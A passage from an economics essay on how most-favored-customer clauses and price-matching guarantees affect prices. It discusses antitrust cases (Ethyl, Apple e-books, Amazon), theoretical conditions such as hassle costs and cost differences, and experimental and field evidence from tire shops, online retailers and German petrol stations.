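A laboratory makes it easier to compare the same market with and without the practices. In a 1984 study, David Grether and Charles Plott set up experimental markets modeled on the Ethyl case. In some, sellers had to use most-favored-customer pricing and announce price changes in advance. They could sell only at announced prices, which every buyer could see at all times, so they could not offer secret discounts. The control markets had none of these practices.

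Prices in the control markets stayed close to the competitive level. According to Holt and Scheffman, the practices together raised prices to about halfway between the competitive price and the Cournot price. Grether and Plott had argued that prices should rise further, to the lowest of the prices that the individual firms would have chosen for the whole industry. But sellers rarely managed to use the advance announcements to coordinate an increase even to the Cournot price.

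The experiments are therefore evidence that the package of practices raises prices, and they suggest that its effect has a limit. They provide much less evidence about the effect of the clause itself. Holt and Scheffman point out that Grether and Plott ran too few sessions to separate the effect of each practice, and public prices alone might explain part of the increase.

The best evidence about the clause comes from a rule that sellers didn't choose. Since 1991, makers of branded drugs have had to give Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, the benefit of the best price they offer to private buyers. A discount to a private buyer could therefore cost the company money on its Medicaid sales. Fiona Scott Morton's *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (1997) examined how prices of different kinds of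 drugs changed after the rule took effect.

Prices of branded drugs that faced generic competition rose by 4 percent on average. Prices of patented brands, which had no generic competitors, did not rise significantly. Generic drug makers also raised their prices, and raised them more in markets with fewer sellers. Prices charged to hospitals changed little.

This pattern fits Cooper's model well. The best-price rule bound only the branded companies, so a generic maker was in the position of seller B, whose competitor had become less likely to cut its price. If the rule had raised prices only because discounts had become more expensive, the prices of patented drugs should have risen too. Because the law imposed the rule, the increase also can't simply reflect companies adopting such clauses when they already expect higher prices. The drug market is unusual, though, and a 4 percent increase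 falls far short of the monopoly prices that some of the theory predicts.

### Clauses adopted alone and clauses that are part of an agreement

A most-favored-customer clause, like a price-matching guarantee, does not require an agreement among competitors, which makes it hard to challenge under the Sherman Act. The issue in the Ethyl case was whether the government could challenge the clauses without one.

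In the 1970s, only four companies made the lead compounds that refiners added to petrol to prevent engine knock. FTC (1979) charged that Ethyl and DuPont had most-favored-customer clauses in their standard contracts. It also challenged advance notice of price increases and the practice of quoting only prices that included delivery. The commission's opinion, FTC (1983), held that the companies had followed these practices independently and in parallel, and that this had reduced competition enough to violate section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. The case did not depend on an agreement between the companies. The commission ordered the two leading producers to stop using the clause.

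The companies appealed, and in *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside. According to the opinion, published by the legal database Midpage, the companies had adopted the practices "independently and unilaterally" and at different times. The court held that, without an agreement, the FTC needed some other sign of wrongdoing, such as an intent to harm competition or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Ethyl had begun using the clause when it was the only producer, so it had no competitor to collude with.

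The facts also made it hard to show that the clauses had suppressed competition. Quimbee's *Ethyl Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a summary of the case, notes that the two smaller producers, Nalco and PPG, competed by offering discounts between 1974 and 1979. Cooper's model predicts roughly this pattern, in which sellers bound by the clauses hold their prices while sellers free to discount do so. But the discounts also let the companies argue that competition had continued. Environmental rules were shrinking the market at the same time, which makes it harder to infer anything from prices.

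A similar clause had a different outcome in the Apple e-books case, where competitors had an agreement. Apple let publishers set the prices of the e-books it sold and took a 30 percent commission. Its contracts required publishers to charge no more on Apple's platform than other online platforms charged, according to Fletcher and Hviid's *Broad Retail Price MFN Clauses*. In 2010, an interviewer asked Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, why anyone would pay $14.99 for a book that Amazon sold for $9.99. He replied that the prices would be the same.

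Lawyers call this a parity clause. As with a most-favored-customer clause, a low price in one place costs the seller money in another. If Amazon kept selling a book for $9.99, the publisher had to charge $9.99 at Apple too, and would keep about $7 instead of about $10.50. Each publisher therefore had a strong reason to stop Amazon from setting its own prices. Several of the largest acted together to do so, and e-book prices rose.

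The courts found that Apple had organized a conspiracy among the publishers and used the parity clause to help carry it out. The Second Circuit upheld that finding in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's appeal in 2016. The ruling didn't make parity clauses illegal in themselves. Apple's case differed from Ethyl's because there was evidence that competitors had acted together, and that difference could also matter to AI developers who want to cooperate on safeguards.

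European authorities have paid more attention to how much of the market a clause covers. Fletcher and Hviid distinguish broad parity clauses, which apply to a supplier's prices through every other channel, from narrow ones, which apply only to prices on the supplier's own website. A broad clause can protect a platform from cheaper competitors. If a new hotel-booking site charges hotels a lower commission, they can't pass the saving on to that site's users without also lowering their prices on the larger sites. The small booking site Skoosh complained to the UK authorities about this. In 2014 the UK competition authority banned broad clauses on price-comparison sites for private motor insurance, but allowed narrow ones.

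### The case against Amazon

Amazon had a broad parity clause for independent merchants in Europe. Fletcher and Hviid report that Amazon defended the clause as necessary for customers who expect low prices, then dropped it after the British and German authorities investigated. The American case concerns similar practices, but it had not reached trial by early December 2026.

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, claiming that it had illegally maintained its monopolies, partly through "anti-discounting" conduct. Such a case doesn't require an agreement among competitors, because US law also restricts what a monopolist may do alone. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes 2026) reports the FTC's claim that until 2019 Amazon's contracts expressly prohibited lower prices elsewhere. The FTC also says that since 2015, when Amazon finds a lower price on another site, it has disqualified the merchant's offer from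 the Buy Box, the part of a product page through which most shoppers buy. The FTC and the states that joined it put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year.

A merchant that sells 100 units a month on Amazon and 10 on its own website, where it pays no commission, might want to charge $5 less on the website. If it has to offer the same reduction on Amazon to keep its place in the Buy Box, the discount will cost it $50 a month on the website and another $500 on Amazon. It will probably keep both prices high.

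Amazon argues that its practices help consumers. In a motion quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2023), it said that it promptly matches rivals' discounts and features competitively priced offers rather than overpriced ones. Amazon has a point, since a shop has an ordinary interest in not promoting bad deals. But a merchant can satisfy Amazon either by lowering its price on Amazon or by raising it everywhere else. Which response is more common is a factual question. Riley (2026) reports in *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit* that at a December 4 hearing, economists for the two sides disagreed about the policies' effects.

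Judge John Chun will decide the case in Seattle without a jury. The trial is due to begin on March 29, 2027, and he refused in October 2026 to postpone it (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). Both sides have asked him to narrow the issues, and their final replies on those requests are due December 23, according to Rhodes.

California's separate lawsuit relies on Amazon's agreements with merchants and suppliers. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* alleges that merchants can lose the Buy Box, or have to "compensate" Amazon, if other online stores lower their prices. A state judge rejected part of Amazon's defense in April 2026, but the state failed to get an immediate order against the practices, as MLex's *Calif. AG fails to justify preliminary injunction against Amazon, state judge says* reports. The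 trial was set for January 19, 2027, but the judge has since called that date unrealistic.

In October 2026 Chun also allowed some consumers to sue Amazon as a group over prices they paid on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. PYMNTS's *Amazon Faces Class Action Over Alleged Price Inflation on Walmart, eBay* reports that the decision did not establish that Amazon had broken the law, and that Amazon is seeking permission to appeal.

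## When price matching fails to keep prices high

A matched cut from $60 to $59 costs a seller only 50 cents, so the high price lasts only if the cut wins no customers. Economists have since found several ordinary features of shops and shoppers that let a price cut win some customers even when rivals have promised to match it. They have also found other reasons a market with guarantees might have low prices.

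### The trouble of claiming a match

Suppose both sellers charge $60 and promise to match, but claiming a match takes a shopper time and trouble worth $2. One seller cuts its price to $59. The other seller's customers can pay $60 or go to $2 of trouble to get the $59 price. Both are worse than paying $59 at the cheaper seller, so they switch. The seller that cut its price earns $1,599 instead of $800, as it would if its rival had promised nothing. The rival then has the same reason to undercut, and the price falls to $20.

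A deeper cut has the same effect. If the other shop charges $50, claiming a match is better than paying $60, but customers still save $2 by going to the other shop. So when the products are identical, the size of the hassle cost hardly matters. In *Hassle costs* (1999), Hviid and Shaffer called this cost the Achilles' heel of price-matching guarantees. They found that when sellers are alike, even a tiny hassle cost prevents guarantees from raising the price at all.

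The same happens when the products differ a little, so a seller who is $1 cheaper takes only one unit of sales from its rival. Without matching, the price in this market was $40. With a hassle cost of 20 cents, nobody claims a match for a 10-cent cut, so a seller that cuts from $60 to $59.90 earns about $804, slightly more than before. Its rival can gain in the same way, and the price falls back to $40 in small steps.

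In theory, a very small number of buyers who find claiming a nuisance may be enough to destroy the incentive to collude, as Dugar and Sorensen (2006) note in *Hassle Costs, Price-Matching Guarantees and Price Competition*. They tested this prediction in the laboratory. Suppose identical products sell for $60 and these buyers account for one in a thousand of the rival's sales. A cut to $59 attracts them and adds about 78 cents to profit, more than the 50 cents it costs.

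Guarantees can still raise prices if the sellers differ. Suppose that without guarantees a convenient shop charges $44 and a less convenient one charges $40. The convenient shop then promises to match its rival's price, and claiming the match costs a customer $1. Its customers will claim, since that takes $4 off the price. Buying from the rival now saves them only $1, however low its price goes, so the rival can raise its price until it is $1 cheaper. If the convenient shop adds 50 cents to its own price for every dollar the rival adds, the prices settle at $47 and $46.

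With a hassle cost of $4 or more, the prices would have stayed at $44 and $40. More generally, Edlin and Emch write that guarantees don't raise prices if the hassle cost exceeds the difference between the prices the sellers would otherwise charge. Hviid and Shaffer found that even when the hassle cost is below this threshold, prices fall well short of the level that would maximize the sellers' joint profit.

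### Making the match easier to claim

Sellers can reduce hassle costs or compensate customers for them. Edlin and Emch mention a television advertisement in which a small child gets a price match from the electronics chain Circuit City in seconds. Rasputin Records, a shop in Berkeley, gave a free slice of pizza to customers who used a competitor's discount coupon there.

Shell went further in Germany in 2015 with a guarantee that customers don't have to claim. Shell automatically lowers the price for registered customers if it is more than 2 cents a liter above the lowest price in the area (Pollak 2017, *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*). It gets the prices from a public database that the German antitrust authority set up to increase competition. But a rival can still undercut Shell by up to 2 cents a liter without triggering the guarantee.

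Pollak finds that this gap does not necessarily lower prices. In his model, the seller with the guarantee sets its price first and its rival then responds. If the gap is small enough, the average price is at the monopoly level.

A $2 hassle cost creates a similar gap between the two sellers whose products differ a little. Suppose the first posts $60 and promises to match, and the second then chooses its price. The second earns the most, $874, by charging $58. The first loses a few customers at that price but still earns $720. If the second charged $57, the first seller's customers would start claiming the match, and the second would earn only $869.50. If the first seller had set its price first without a guarantee, it would have charged about $43 and earned about $610. The guarantee remains worth giving in this market until the hassle cost reaches about $5.

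This works only if the first seller cannot change its price afterwards. If it could, it would respond to $58 with a lower price, and prices would start falling again. Pollak's reply is therefore more convincing for a catalog with printed prices than for a website that can change its prices every hour.

A seller can also offer a price-matching guarantee and a most-favored-customer clause together. *Matching Own Prices, Rivals' Prices, or Both* (Hviid and Shaffer, 2008) finds that the two promises complement each other. Trost reports that in the paper's model of two sellers in different locations, prices can be above the competitive level if even one seller makes both promises.

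A seller can also pay customers a fixed sum for the effort of claiming a refund. If it promises to refund the difference plus $2, a customer who finds the product elsewhere for $59 pays $57 and spends $2 worth of effort, so they have no reason to switch. Trost finds that such promises can sustain collusion when hassle costs are mild and the sellers compete repeatedly.

### Promises to beat a price

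Under a price-beating guarantee, a seller promises to refund more than the difference between its price and a rival's lower one. The extra refund can make up for buyers' hassle costs, but it can also let the seller undercut its rivals despite their guarantees. Kenneth Corts showed in 1995 that once sellers can promise to beat prices as well as match them, prices return to the competitive level.

A seller can undercut a price-matching rival by raising its own posted price. Suppose two sellers both charge $60 and promise to match any lower posted price. One of them then posts $62 and promises that whenever its posted price is above the lowest in the market, customers will pay the lowest price minus half the difference. Its customers now pay $59. The rival doesn't have to match this, because its promise applies to posted prices and $62 is higher than its own. All the buyers go to the seller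 that posted $62, the rival does the same, and the effective price falls towards $20. One seller is enough to start this, and it can happen even if shoppers have no hassle costs.

But the trick fails if guarantees apply to the price customers pay after refunds. The rival would then owe its own customers the $59 price, and they would have no reason to leave. In *Effective price-matching* (2000), Kaplan showed that this kind of guarantee can restore the monopoly price. Edlin and Emch think such a guarantee also fits the spirit of a promise to have the lowest price. Pollak points out, however, that Kaplan admitted real guarantees more often refer to posted prices.

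Hassle costs also weaken the trick. Suppose the rival charges $60 and the seller has promised to beat the lowest price by only a tenth of the difference. To sell at $59, the seller must post a price of $70, and every customer must then claim an $11 refund. If customers value the trouble of claiming at $2, the purchase costs them $61, and they are better off buying from the rival. The seller would have to post more than $80 to win them over. Such a high price would put off anyone who hadn't read the terms of the guarantee, so this loophole probably matters less in real shops than in theory.

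### A seller with lower costs

So far both sellers have had the same costs and therefore preferred the same common price. Now suppose one of them finds a cheaper supplier and its unit cost falls from $20 to $10. Its best common price is now $55, halfway between its cost and the $100 at which nobody buys. If it cuts its price from $60 to $55 and its rival matches immediately, its profit rises from $1,000 to $1,012.50, while the rival's falls from $800 to $787.50.

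The rival can't prevent this, because it can't raise the common price on its own and its only response is the price match it has already promised. The price falls to $55 but stays far above the competitive level.

A larger cost advantage can end the high price. *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees* (Pate and Datta, 2006) illustrates an argument John Logan and Randall Lutter made in 1989. In the paper's market, ten buyers will each pay up to $10 for one unit. One seller's unit cost is $2, and the other's is either $5 or $8. The low-cost seller can charge $10 and share the market, or charge just less than its rival's cost and take all ten buyers.

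| Rival's unit cost | Low-cost seller's profit from sharing at $10 | Its profit from taking the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| **$5** | $40 | Almost $30 |
| **$8** | $40 | Almost $60 |

If the rival's cost is $5, both sellers do better by matching and charging $10. If it is $8, the low-cost seller prefers to undercut. The two strategies are equally profitable for the low-cost seller when the rival's cost is $6, so undercutting is more profitable only if the cost difference exceeds $4, which is half the margin the low-cost seller could earn at $10.

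The low-cost seller can take the whole market only if its rival doesn't match its price. If the rival had promised to match and did so at $7.99, the low-cost seller would make only five sales and earn about $30, so it would rather leave the price at $10. But the rival would be selling at a loss, so Pate and Datta expect it not to offer the guarantee. In Trost's 2021 model, sellers never have to honor a clause at a price below their costs, because he thinks they would eventually abandon a promise that loses money.

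The guarantee is better at keeping prices high when sellers have equal costs. Kim and Kwon (2018), in *Guaranteed lowest prices*, correct Logan and Lutter's proof for this case and extend it to sellers that set their prices in turn. When both sellers match, the collusive price is then the only outcome. Kim and Kwon conclude that guarantees unambiguously help sellers collude, but their model leaves out the hassle costs and cost differences that weaken the guarantee in other cases.

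### Shoppers who start comparing prices

Edlin's argument about uninformed customers took as given which customers were informed. Chen, Narasimhan and Zhang argued in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* (2001) that a guarantee can itself lead more customers to compare prices.

They had in mind people who prefer a particular shop but like to save money. Without a guarantee, these people gain little by looking up a competitor's price, because they don't want to shop there. A guarantee lets them get the lower price at their favorite shop.

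Suppose a shop with a unit cost of $20 charges $60 while its rival runs a sale at $50. The shop has 100 loyal customers, and 50 of them would check the rival's price if doing so could save them money. Without a price-matching guarantee, all 100 pay $60, and the shop earns $4,000. With a guarantee, the 50 who check pay $50, and the shop earns $3,500.

The guarantee also makes it cheaper for the shop to hold a sale of its own. Suppose cutting the price from $60 to $50 would attract 25 bargain hunters, who would add $750 in profit. Without the guarantee, the shop would give up $10 on each of its 100 loyal customers, or $1,000, so the sale would lose money. If half of those customers were already getting the lower price through the guarantee, the shop would give up only $500. The guarantee makes the sale profitable if more than 25 of the 100 loyal customers compare prices.

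Chen, Narasimhan and Zhang accept that guarantees also weaken competition in the usual way, but find that the extra searching can outweigh this effect when customers differ in their loyalty and in how easily they can compare prices. Average prices and profits can then be lower than if nobody could offer a guarantee.

Their model also fits some everyday facts better than the collusion theory does. Shops that offer guarantees still hold sales, and customers still claim matches. Neither would happen if guarantees removed every reason to undercut. The paper also mentions that Crazy Eddie and Nobody Beats the Wiz, two electronics chains that economists often used as examples of collusion through price matching, later went bankrupt. This is weaker evidence, since a retailer can fail for many reasons.

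Whether guarantees lead to more searching depends on the shoppers. Someone who trusts a guarantee may stop comparing prices, and several other models predict higher prices for this reason. *Price Guarantees, Consumer Search, and Hassle Costs* finds that guarantees have no effect on prices when searching takes little effort, claiming a price match takes a lot, and few shoppers are uninformed. When searching takes enough effort, two shops with guarantees can earn more by alternating between high and low prices.

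### Stores that sell their own brands

A supermarket that sells both a well-known coffee brand and its own cheaper version has an extra reason to charge a lot for the brand, because customers who switch to the store's coffee bring in more profit. In *The price-matching dilemma*, Constantinou and Bernhardt (2018) show how price matching can start a price war between such stores.

In one model, two stores at opposite ends of a street sell the same two brands. Each store also sells a generic version of a different one of these brands, so the two stores overprice different brands. Shoppers can see whether a store matches prices before they visit, but they learn the prices only when they arrive. By promising to match, a store assures them that it won't overcharge for either brand.

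Their formulas give the following prices if shoppers value each brand at anything up to $10, brands cost the store $4.50 and generics cost nothing. The example also assumes that half the shoppers value the generic as much as the brand, and the rest value it half as much.

| | Neither store matches | Both stores match |
|---|---|---|
| **Brand that competes with the store's generic** | $8.08 | $7.25 |
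| **Other brand** | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| **Generic** | $3.33 | $3.00 |
| **Profit per shopper** | $2.43 | $2.39 |

A store that matches alone earns less from each shopper but attracts more of them. With these numbers, its total profit rises if its share of shoppers grows from 50 percent to about 51 percent. The other store then has the same reason to match. Once both match, each has half the shoppers again and earns less than before, so this is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in low prices.

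Both stores match if shoppers can easily travel between them, and neither does if travel is hard. In between, each will match only if it expects the other to.

Constantinou and Bernhardt wanted to explain a price war among British supermarkets. Tesco had promised to match competitors' prices on branded goods and refunded the difference automatically at the checkout, so hassle costs can't explain why prices fell there. Constantinou and Bernhardt acknowledge that cheaper new competitors also hurt the supermarkets. In the example above, matching reduces profit per shopper by less than 2 percent, so it may have played only a small part in the price war.

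Their model also leaves out the price competition that guarantees are supposed to suppress. Because no shopper sees prices in advance, a store can't win customers by cutting them. Stores therefore charge monopoly prices even without guarantees, and a guarantee can hardly raise those prices. This makes the argument strongest for stores with thousands of products, which customers choose by reputation, and weaker for a product such as a television, whose price shoppers can look up in advance.

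### A guarantee as a sign of low prices

Shoppers who don't know prices in advance may also use a guarantee to identify a cheap shop. Moorthy and Winter (2002), in *Price-Matching Guarantees*, argue that a low-priced shop can offer one to attract customers who have not compared prices. The guarantee is a reliable sign of low prices because shoppers who have compared prices would claim refunds from an expensive shop that offered it.

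For example, suppose one shop charges $40, and another has a unit cost of $45 and charges $55. If the expensive shop promises to match prices, 10 uninformed shoppers come in expecting a bargain and pay $55, so it earns $100 from them. But 30 informed shoppers claim the $40 price, and it loses $5 on each, or $150. The shop does better without the guarantee, so uninformed shoppers who see a guarantee can reasonably expect a low price.

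If the expensive shop's unit cost were $35, however, it would make a $5 profit on each informed shopper who claimed a match. It would then copy the guarantee, and shoppers would no longer learn anything from it. Pollak therefore says the signaling result applies to markets with very different sellers.

A guarantee can also become a less reliable signal of low prices because people trust it. *Price Matching Guarantees as a Direct Signal of Low Prices* (2019) explains that if people believe shops with guarantees are cheap, those who dislike comparing prices will shop there without checking. The shops then lose fewer customers when they raise their prices, so they raise them. In earlier models, guarantees avoid this problem only when the firms differ enough. Retailers that buy the same product from the same producer may not differ much in cost, though they can differ in other ways. Moorthy and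 Zhang, in *Price matching by vertically differentiated retailers*, find that when shops differ enough in service quality, only those with poor service offer guarantees.

Signaling doesn't rule out collusion, and Moorthy and Winter find conditions that strengthen the case for collusion as an explanation. But because a guarantee can signal low prices, an antitrust authority can't infer high prices from a guarantee alone. Where only the cheapest shop has a guarantee, it may help shoppers find that shop.

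### When the collusion result holds

Most of these models assume that sellers can supply as much as customers want at the chosen price. Trost describes a 2013 model by Norovsambuu Tumennasan in which two sellers instead choose their capacity before setting prices. If capacity is expensive enough, price matching leaves the price unchanged or lowers it. *Output Decisions and Price Matching* finds that when firms choose how much to produce, matching benefits consumers in markets with many firms, where Edlin had worried that guarantees could keep prices high.

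The table lists the conditions for a high price, with thresholds from the examples above where the theory gives no general figure.

| Condition for a high price | Price if the condition fails | How large the failure must be |
|---|---|---|
| **Claiming a match is free of trouble** | The price without guarantees, or somewhat more if sellers differ | Any hassle cost if sellers are alike and set prices at the same time; about $5 in the example where one sets its price first |
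| **Guarantees cover the price customers actually pay** | The competitive price | One seller with a suitable price-beating promise |
| **Sellers have similar costs** | A lower common price, or just below the higher-cost seller's cost | Any difference lowers the common price; a gap above $4 ends it in Pate and Datta's market |
| **Guarantees don't lead many loyal customers to compare prices** | Possibly lower than without guarantees | More than a quarter of loyal customers in the example |
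| **Shoppers know prices before choosing a store** | Lower on some brands, or low at the shops that match | About one shopper in a hundred changing stores in the supermarket example |
| **Sellers don't have to pay much for capacity** | Unchanged or lower | Depends on demand and on the cost of capacity |

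## What experiments and market data show about price matching

Few real shops meet all of the conditions for a high price, and it is hard to work out from theory alone how much each unmet condition matters. To find out, some economists build small laboratory markets where they control the costs and the guarantees. Others compare prices in actual shops with and without guarantees.

### Sellers in the laboratory

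In *Are low-price promises collusion guarantees*, Fatás Juberías and Máñez Castillejo (2007) had pairs of people act as sellers in the same position, with somewhat different products. Some pairs had no price-matching guarantees. In other pairs, a market rule set the price of every sale at the lower of the two posted prices. In the remaining pairs, each seller decided whether to promise to match the other's price.

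*Are Low Prices Compromises Collusion Guarantees*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that prices came close to the competitive level without guarantees. When the rules required sellers to match prices, prices rose quickly to the full collusive level. When sellers could choose, nearly all of them promised to match, and prices ended up very close to the collusive level. The competitive and collusive levels correspond to $40 and $60 in the earlier example of two sellers with differing products.

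The result from sellers who could choose whether to offer guarantees is more useful, because the collusion theory depends on sellers adopting them voluntarily. These sellers also had to arrive at the high price themselves, since matching supports lower common prices too.

Pate and Datta tested their model with both equal and unequal seller costs. With equal costs, price-matching guarantees raised prices significantly. With unequal costs, sellers offered guarantees less often, average prices were lower, and prices approached the collusive level more slowly, but prices were still higher than in markets without guarantees.

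In Pate and Datta's model, sellers can keep prices high despite a small difference in their costs, but they conclude from the experiment that merely having different costs may reduce collusion. If so, high prices are harder to sustain than the model implies, since real shops rarely have identical costs.

These experiments are good evidence that guarantees raise prices when sellers are alike and a match is certain. Under the imposed rule, every buyer got the lower price automatically, but in real shops some customers don't notice a lower price or don't bother to claim it.

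### Supermarkets and tire shops

Hess and Gerstner (1991) studied prices before and after a local supermarket began matching its competitors' prices. *On the Use of Low-Price Guarantees to Discourage Price-Cutting* (Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer, 2005) reports that prices at different supermarkets became more alike, and that the average price of products covered by the guarantee rose slightly compared with other products. This comparison is useful because a general rise in grocery prices would have affected both groups.

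But these guarantees were unusual. The supermarkets matched the prices of a cheaper chain, Food Lion, by lowering their own shelf prices, so customers had nothing to claim. They also regularly published the prices of more than 9,000 products, which makes it easier for competitors to follow each other's prices even without a guarantee. Another supermarket in the study had a guarantee the whole time, so the guarantees may already have had much of their effect before the study began.

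Tire shops offer a wider range of guarantees. Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer (2000), in *Promises to match or beat the competition*, collected advertised prices for one size of tire from Sunday newspapers across the United States. They estimated that the tire cost about $4 (10 percent) more in markets where every shop advertised a guarantee than in markets where none did. A shop's own guarantee had no significant effect on its price.

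That combination fits the collusion theory, in which a guarantee affects rivals' prices. It would also appear if guarantees were more common in cities where tires were expensive for another reason, such as high rents.

In their 2005 paper, the three economists compared pairs of shops instead of cities. Suppose a shop without a guarantee charges $70 for a tire, and a nearby shop with a guarantee charges $64. The first shop could cut its price to $65 without giving anyone a reason to claim a match, so if it stays at $70, the other shop's guarantee isn't the reason. If instead the shop with the guarantee charges $70 and the other charges $64, the guarantee may be keeping the cheaper shop from going below $64, or it may have no effect.

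They applied this test to 143 pairs of advertisements for the same make and model in the same newspaper on the same day. The newspapers came from 27 US cities in the autumn of 1996. A pair passes if the shop with the guarantee charges at least as much as the shop without one.

| Type of guarantee | Pairs | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches any price, or wording unclear** | 36 | 86% |
| **Matches advertised prices only** | 8 | 25% |
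| **Beats any price, or wording unclear** | 28 | 61% |
| **Beats advertised prices only** | 71 | 32% |

Overall, 75 percent of the pairs with a price-matching guarantee pass, compared with 40 percent of those with a price-beating guarantee. This supports the theoretical arguments that price-beating promises are worse at keeping prices high and that a guarantee works better if it covers the prices customers actually pay.

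In 70 of the 143 pairs, the shop without a guarantee was more expensive, so its rival's guarantee can't have been keeping its price up. The pairs that pass show only that a guarantee could have kept prices up, because an expensive shop might offer one just to keep its most price-conscious customers. The 86 percent figure depends on how one reads vague slogans such as "We won't be undersold", because most of the price-matching advertisements didn't make clear which prices they covered.

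Neither tire study measured what customers paid after claiming refunds. Mamadehussene's *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees* (2021) estimated this with a model of the tire market. It found that guarantees raised prices by discouraging price cuts more than they lowered prices by encouraging customers to compare, and that customers paid between 1 and 8 percent more than they would have without guarantees. The paper inferred this from price data alone, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model describes the market.

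By contrast, a British study found that a supermarket's promise to beat its competitors' prices led to lower prices. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues (2021) report in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* that Mañez studied the promise, made in the mid-1990s, by following prices at three supermarkets in South Coventry. His finding agrees with the tire results for price-beating guarantees, although three shops in one part of one city are a small sample.

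### Online stores

By 2012, many shoppers were looking at televisions in Best Buy's stores and then buying them more cheaply online. Best Buy responded by matching the prices of Amazon and other large websites. According to Digital Commerce 360, it tried this over a holiday season and made it permanent in 2013. Target also promised to match Amazon.

Zhuo (2017), in *Do Low-Price Guarantees Guarantee Low Prices*, examined how other retailers' price-matching guarantees affected prices on Amazon, which had offered no such guarantee. She took price histories from online price trackers' charts and analyzed them in two ways. One compared the change in the affected prices with the change over the same period in prices that the guarantees should not have affected. The other looked for a sudden jump in prices when the guarantees began. Both showed that the guarantees had raised Amazon's prices by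 about six percentage points. Prices rose more for items with lower initial prices.

This is the strongest field evidence for the collusion theory. Amazon had given no guarantee, so Edlin's explanation, that shops with guarantees may raise their prices to exploit customers who don't compare prices, doesn't apply to it. But Amazon did have less to gain from undercutting chains that would match its prices. If it had been charging $90 for an item the chains sold for $100, a 6 percent increase would have brought its price to $95.40, cutting its discount by about half.

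The chains chose when to start matching, and they started because online competition was hurting them. Zhuo's comparisons rule out many other explanations, but something else that affected the same products at the same time could still account for part of the increase. Target has since ended its guarantee, according to NetChoice, a trade association that disputes the FTC's claims against Amazon. If the guarantee was keeping Amazon's prices up, ending it should have let some of those prices fall, and researchers could check whether they did.

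Bottasso, Robbiano and Marocco (2025), in *Price matching in online retail*, found that prices at Newegg, an online electronics store, were 4.7 percent higher while its guarantee was in effect and for up to five days afterwards. The prices of a competitor without a guarantee didn't change. Most of the increase came from expensive, prominent products with good ratings.

The rival's prices showed no sign that Newegg's guarantee discouraged it from cutting them. Bottasso and colleagues think price discrimination or signaling fits the results better. Newegg could charge more to customers who took the guarantee as a sign of a good price and didn't compare prices, while those who did compare could claim the difference. The guarantee also applied only for limited periods, which may have been too short for a competitor to change its prices.

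### Shell and the midday price increases

German petrol stations can change their prices at any time. In early 2015 their prices usually started high in the morning, fell until about 6 p.m. and went back up in the evening. Cabral and colleagues studied how this pattern changed after Shell introduced its price-matching guarantee on May 27.

Aral and Shell are the two largest fuel station chains in Germany. On June 24, 150 of the 254 Aral stations in the study region raised their prices by 3 cents a liter at 12:01 p.m. Within three hours, 168 of Shell's 189 stations there had raised theirs. Over the next few weeks, nearly all the stations of both chains began doing this every day. Other brands such as Esso, Jet and Total followed, usually at about 12:30, and most of the unbranded stations came later.

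Cabral and colleagues argue that the guarantee made it easier to start this pattern. Most theories of collusion concern whether sellers will keep to a high price once they reach it. Petrol stations can respond to a price cut within minutes, so the harder part for them may be getting everyone to raise prices in the first place.

Suppose a station near a Shell sells 1,000 liters over an afternoon at a margin of 10 cents a liter, and Shell raises its price by 3 cents. If the station matches the increase and keeps its customers, it earns €130. If it leaves its price alone and wins 400 liters of sales from Shell, it earns €140, so it does better not to match. But if Shell's guarantee keeps half of those sales at Shell, the station earns only €120 by leaving its price alone, so it does better to match the increase.

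The 2-cent gap in Shell's guarantee weakens this explanation. When Shell charged 3 cents a liter more than its neighbor, registered customers could still save 2 cents a liter by switching, compared with 3 cents without the guarantee. The guarantee would therefore have kept only the drivers who would make a detour to save 3 cents a liter but not 2.

To test their theory, Cabral and colleagues used 57,922 daily observations of non-Shell stations in and around the Ruhr and Rhineland. Shell's guarantee covered most of the ten stations nearest to each Shell station but excluded some unbranded ones. Covered stations were much more likely to adopt the midday increase. The effect of coverage was also larger close to a Shell station, where more drivers presumably had a Shell card. It was about 5.4 percentage points larger for stations that were one standard deviation (a bit over a kilometer) closer.

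As a check, they repeated the analysis using the distance to the nearest station of Aral, which had led the price increases but had no guarantee. Being covered by Shell's guarantee didn't matter significantly more at shorter distances to Aral, which suggests that being near a Shell station in particular mattered. They also found no midday increases in 2014, so the pattern wasn't simply seasonal.

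Still, their main regression supports the theory less than the 5.4-point figure suggests. Among the stations Shell's guarantee covered, distance from a Shell station made almost no difference to the chance of a midday increase. The 5.4 points come from the stations it didn't cover, which were less likely to raise prices the nearer they were to a Shell. Shell chose which stations to leave out, and it may have left out ones that tended to keep prices low anyway. Cabral and colleagues correct for this choice with a standard statistical method, but the method depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

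Stations also copied their neighbors. A station was 20 percentage points more likely to raise its price at midday if the nearest station had done so the day before. So once enough stations had adopted the new pattern, it could have spread from Aral and Shell to others even if the guarantee had little further effect.

From noon onwards, prices were about 1 cent a liter higher on days when a station made the midday increase. Comparing prices before and after June 24, Cabral and colleagues estimate an increase of about 2 cents at 1:30 p.m. An earlier study by Wilhelm found an increase of 1.68 cents after the guarantee began. Petrol cost roughly €1.45 a liter, so these increases were about 0.7 to 1.4 percent. But stations earn so little on each liter that even one cent matters.

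Cabral and colleagues acknowledge that anything else that raised margins that summer could have contributed to a before-and-after difference. The German antitrust authority had already strongly suspected tacit collusion among petrol stations after an inquiry that began in 2008. Shell's guarantee may therefore have helped companies that were already good at coordinating, and the same guarantee might do much less in another industry.

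### Why shops differ from the laboratory

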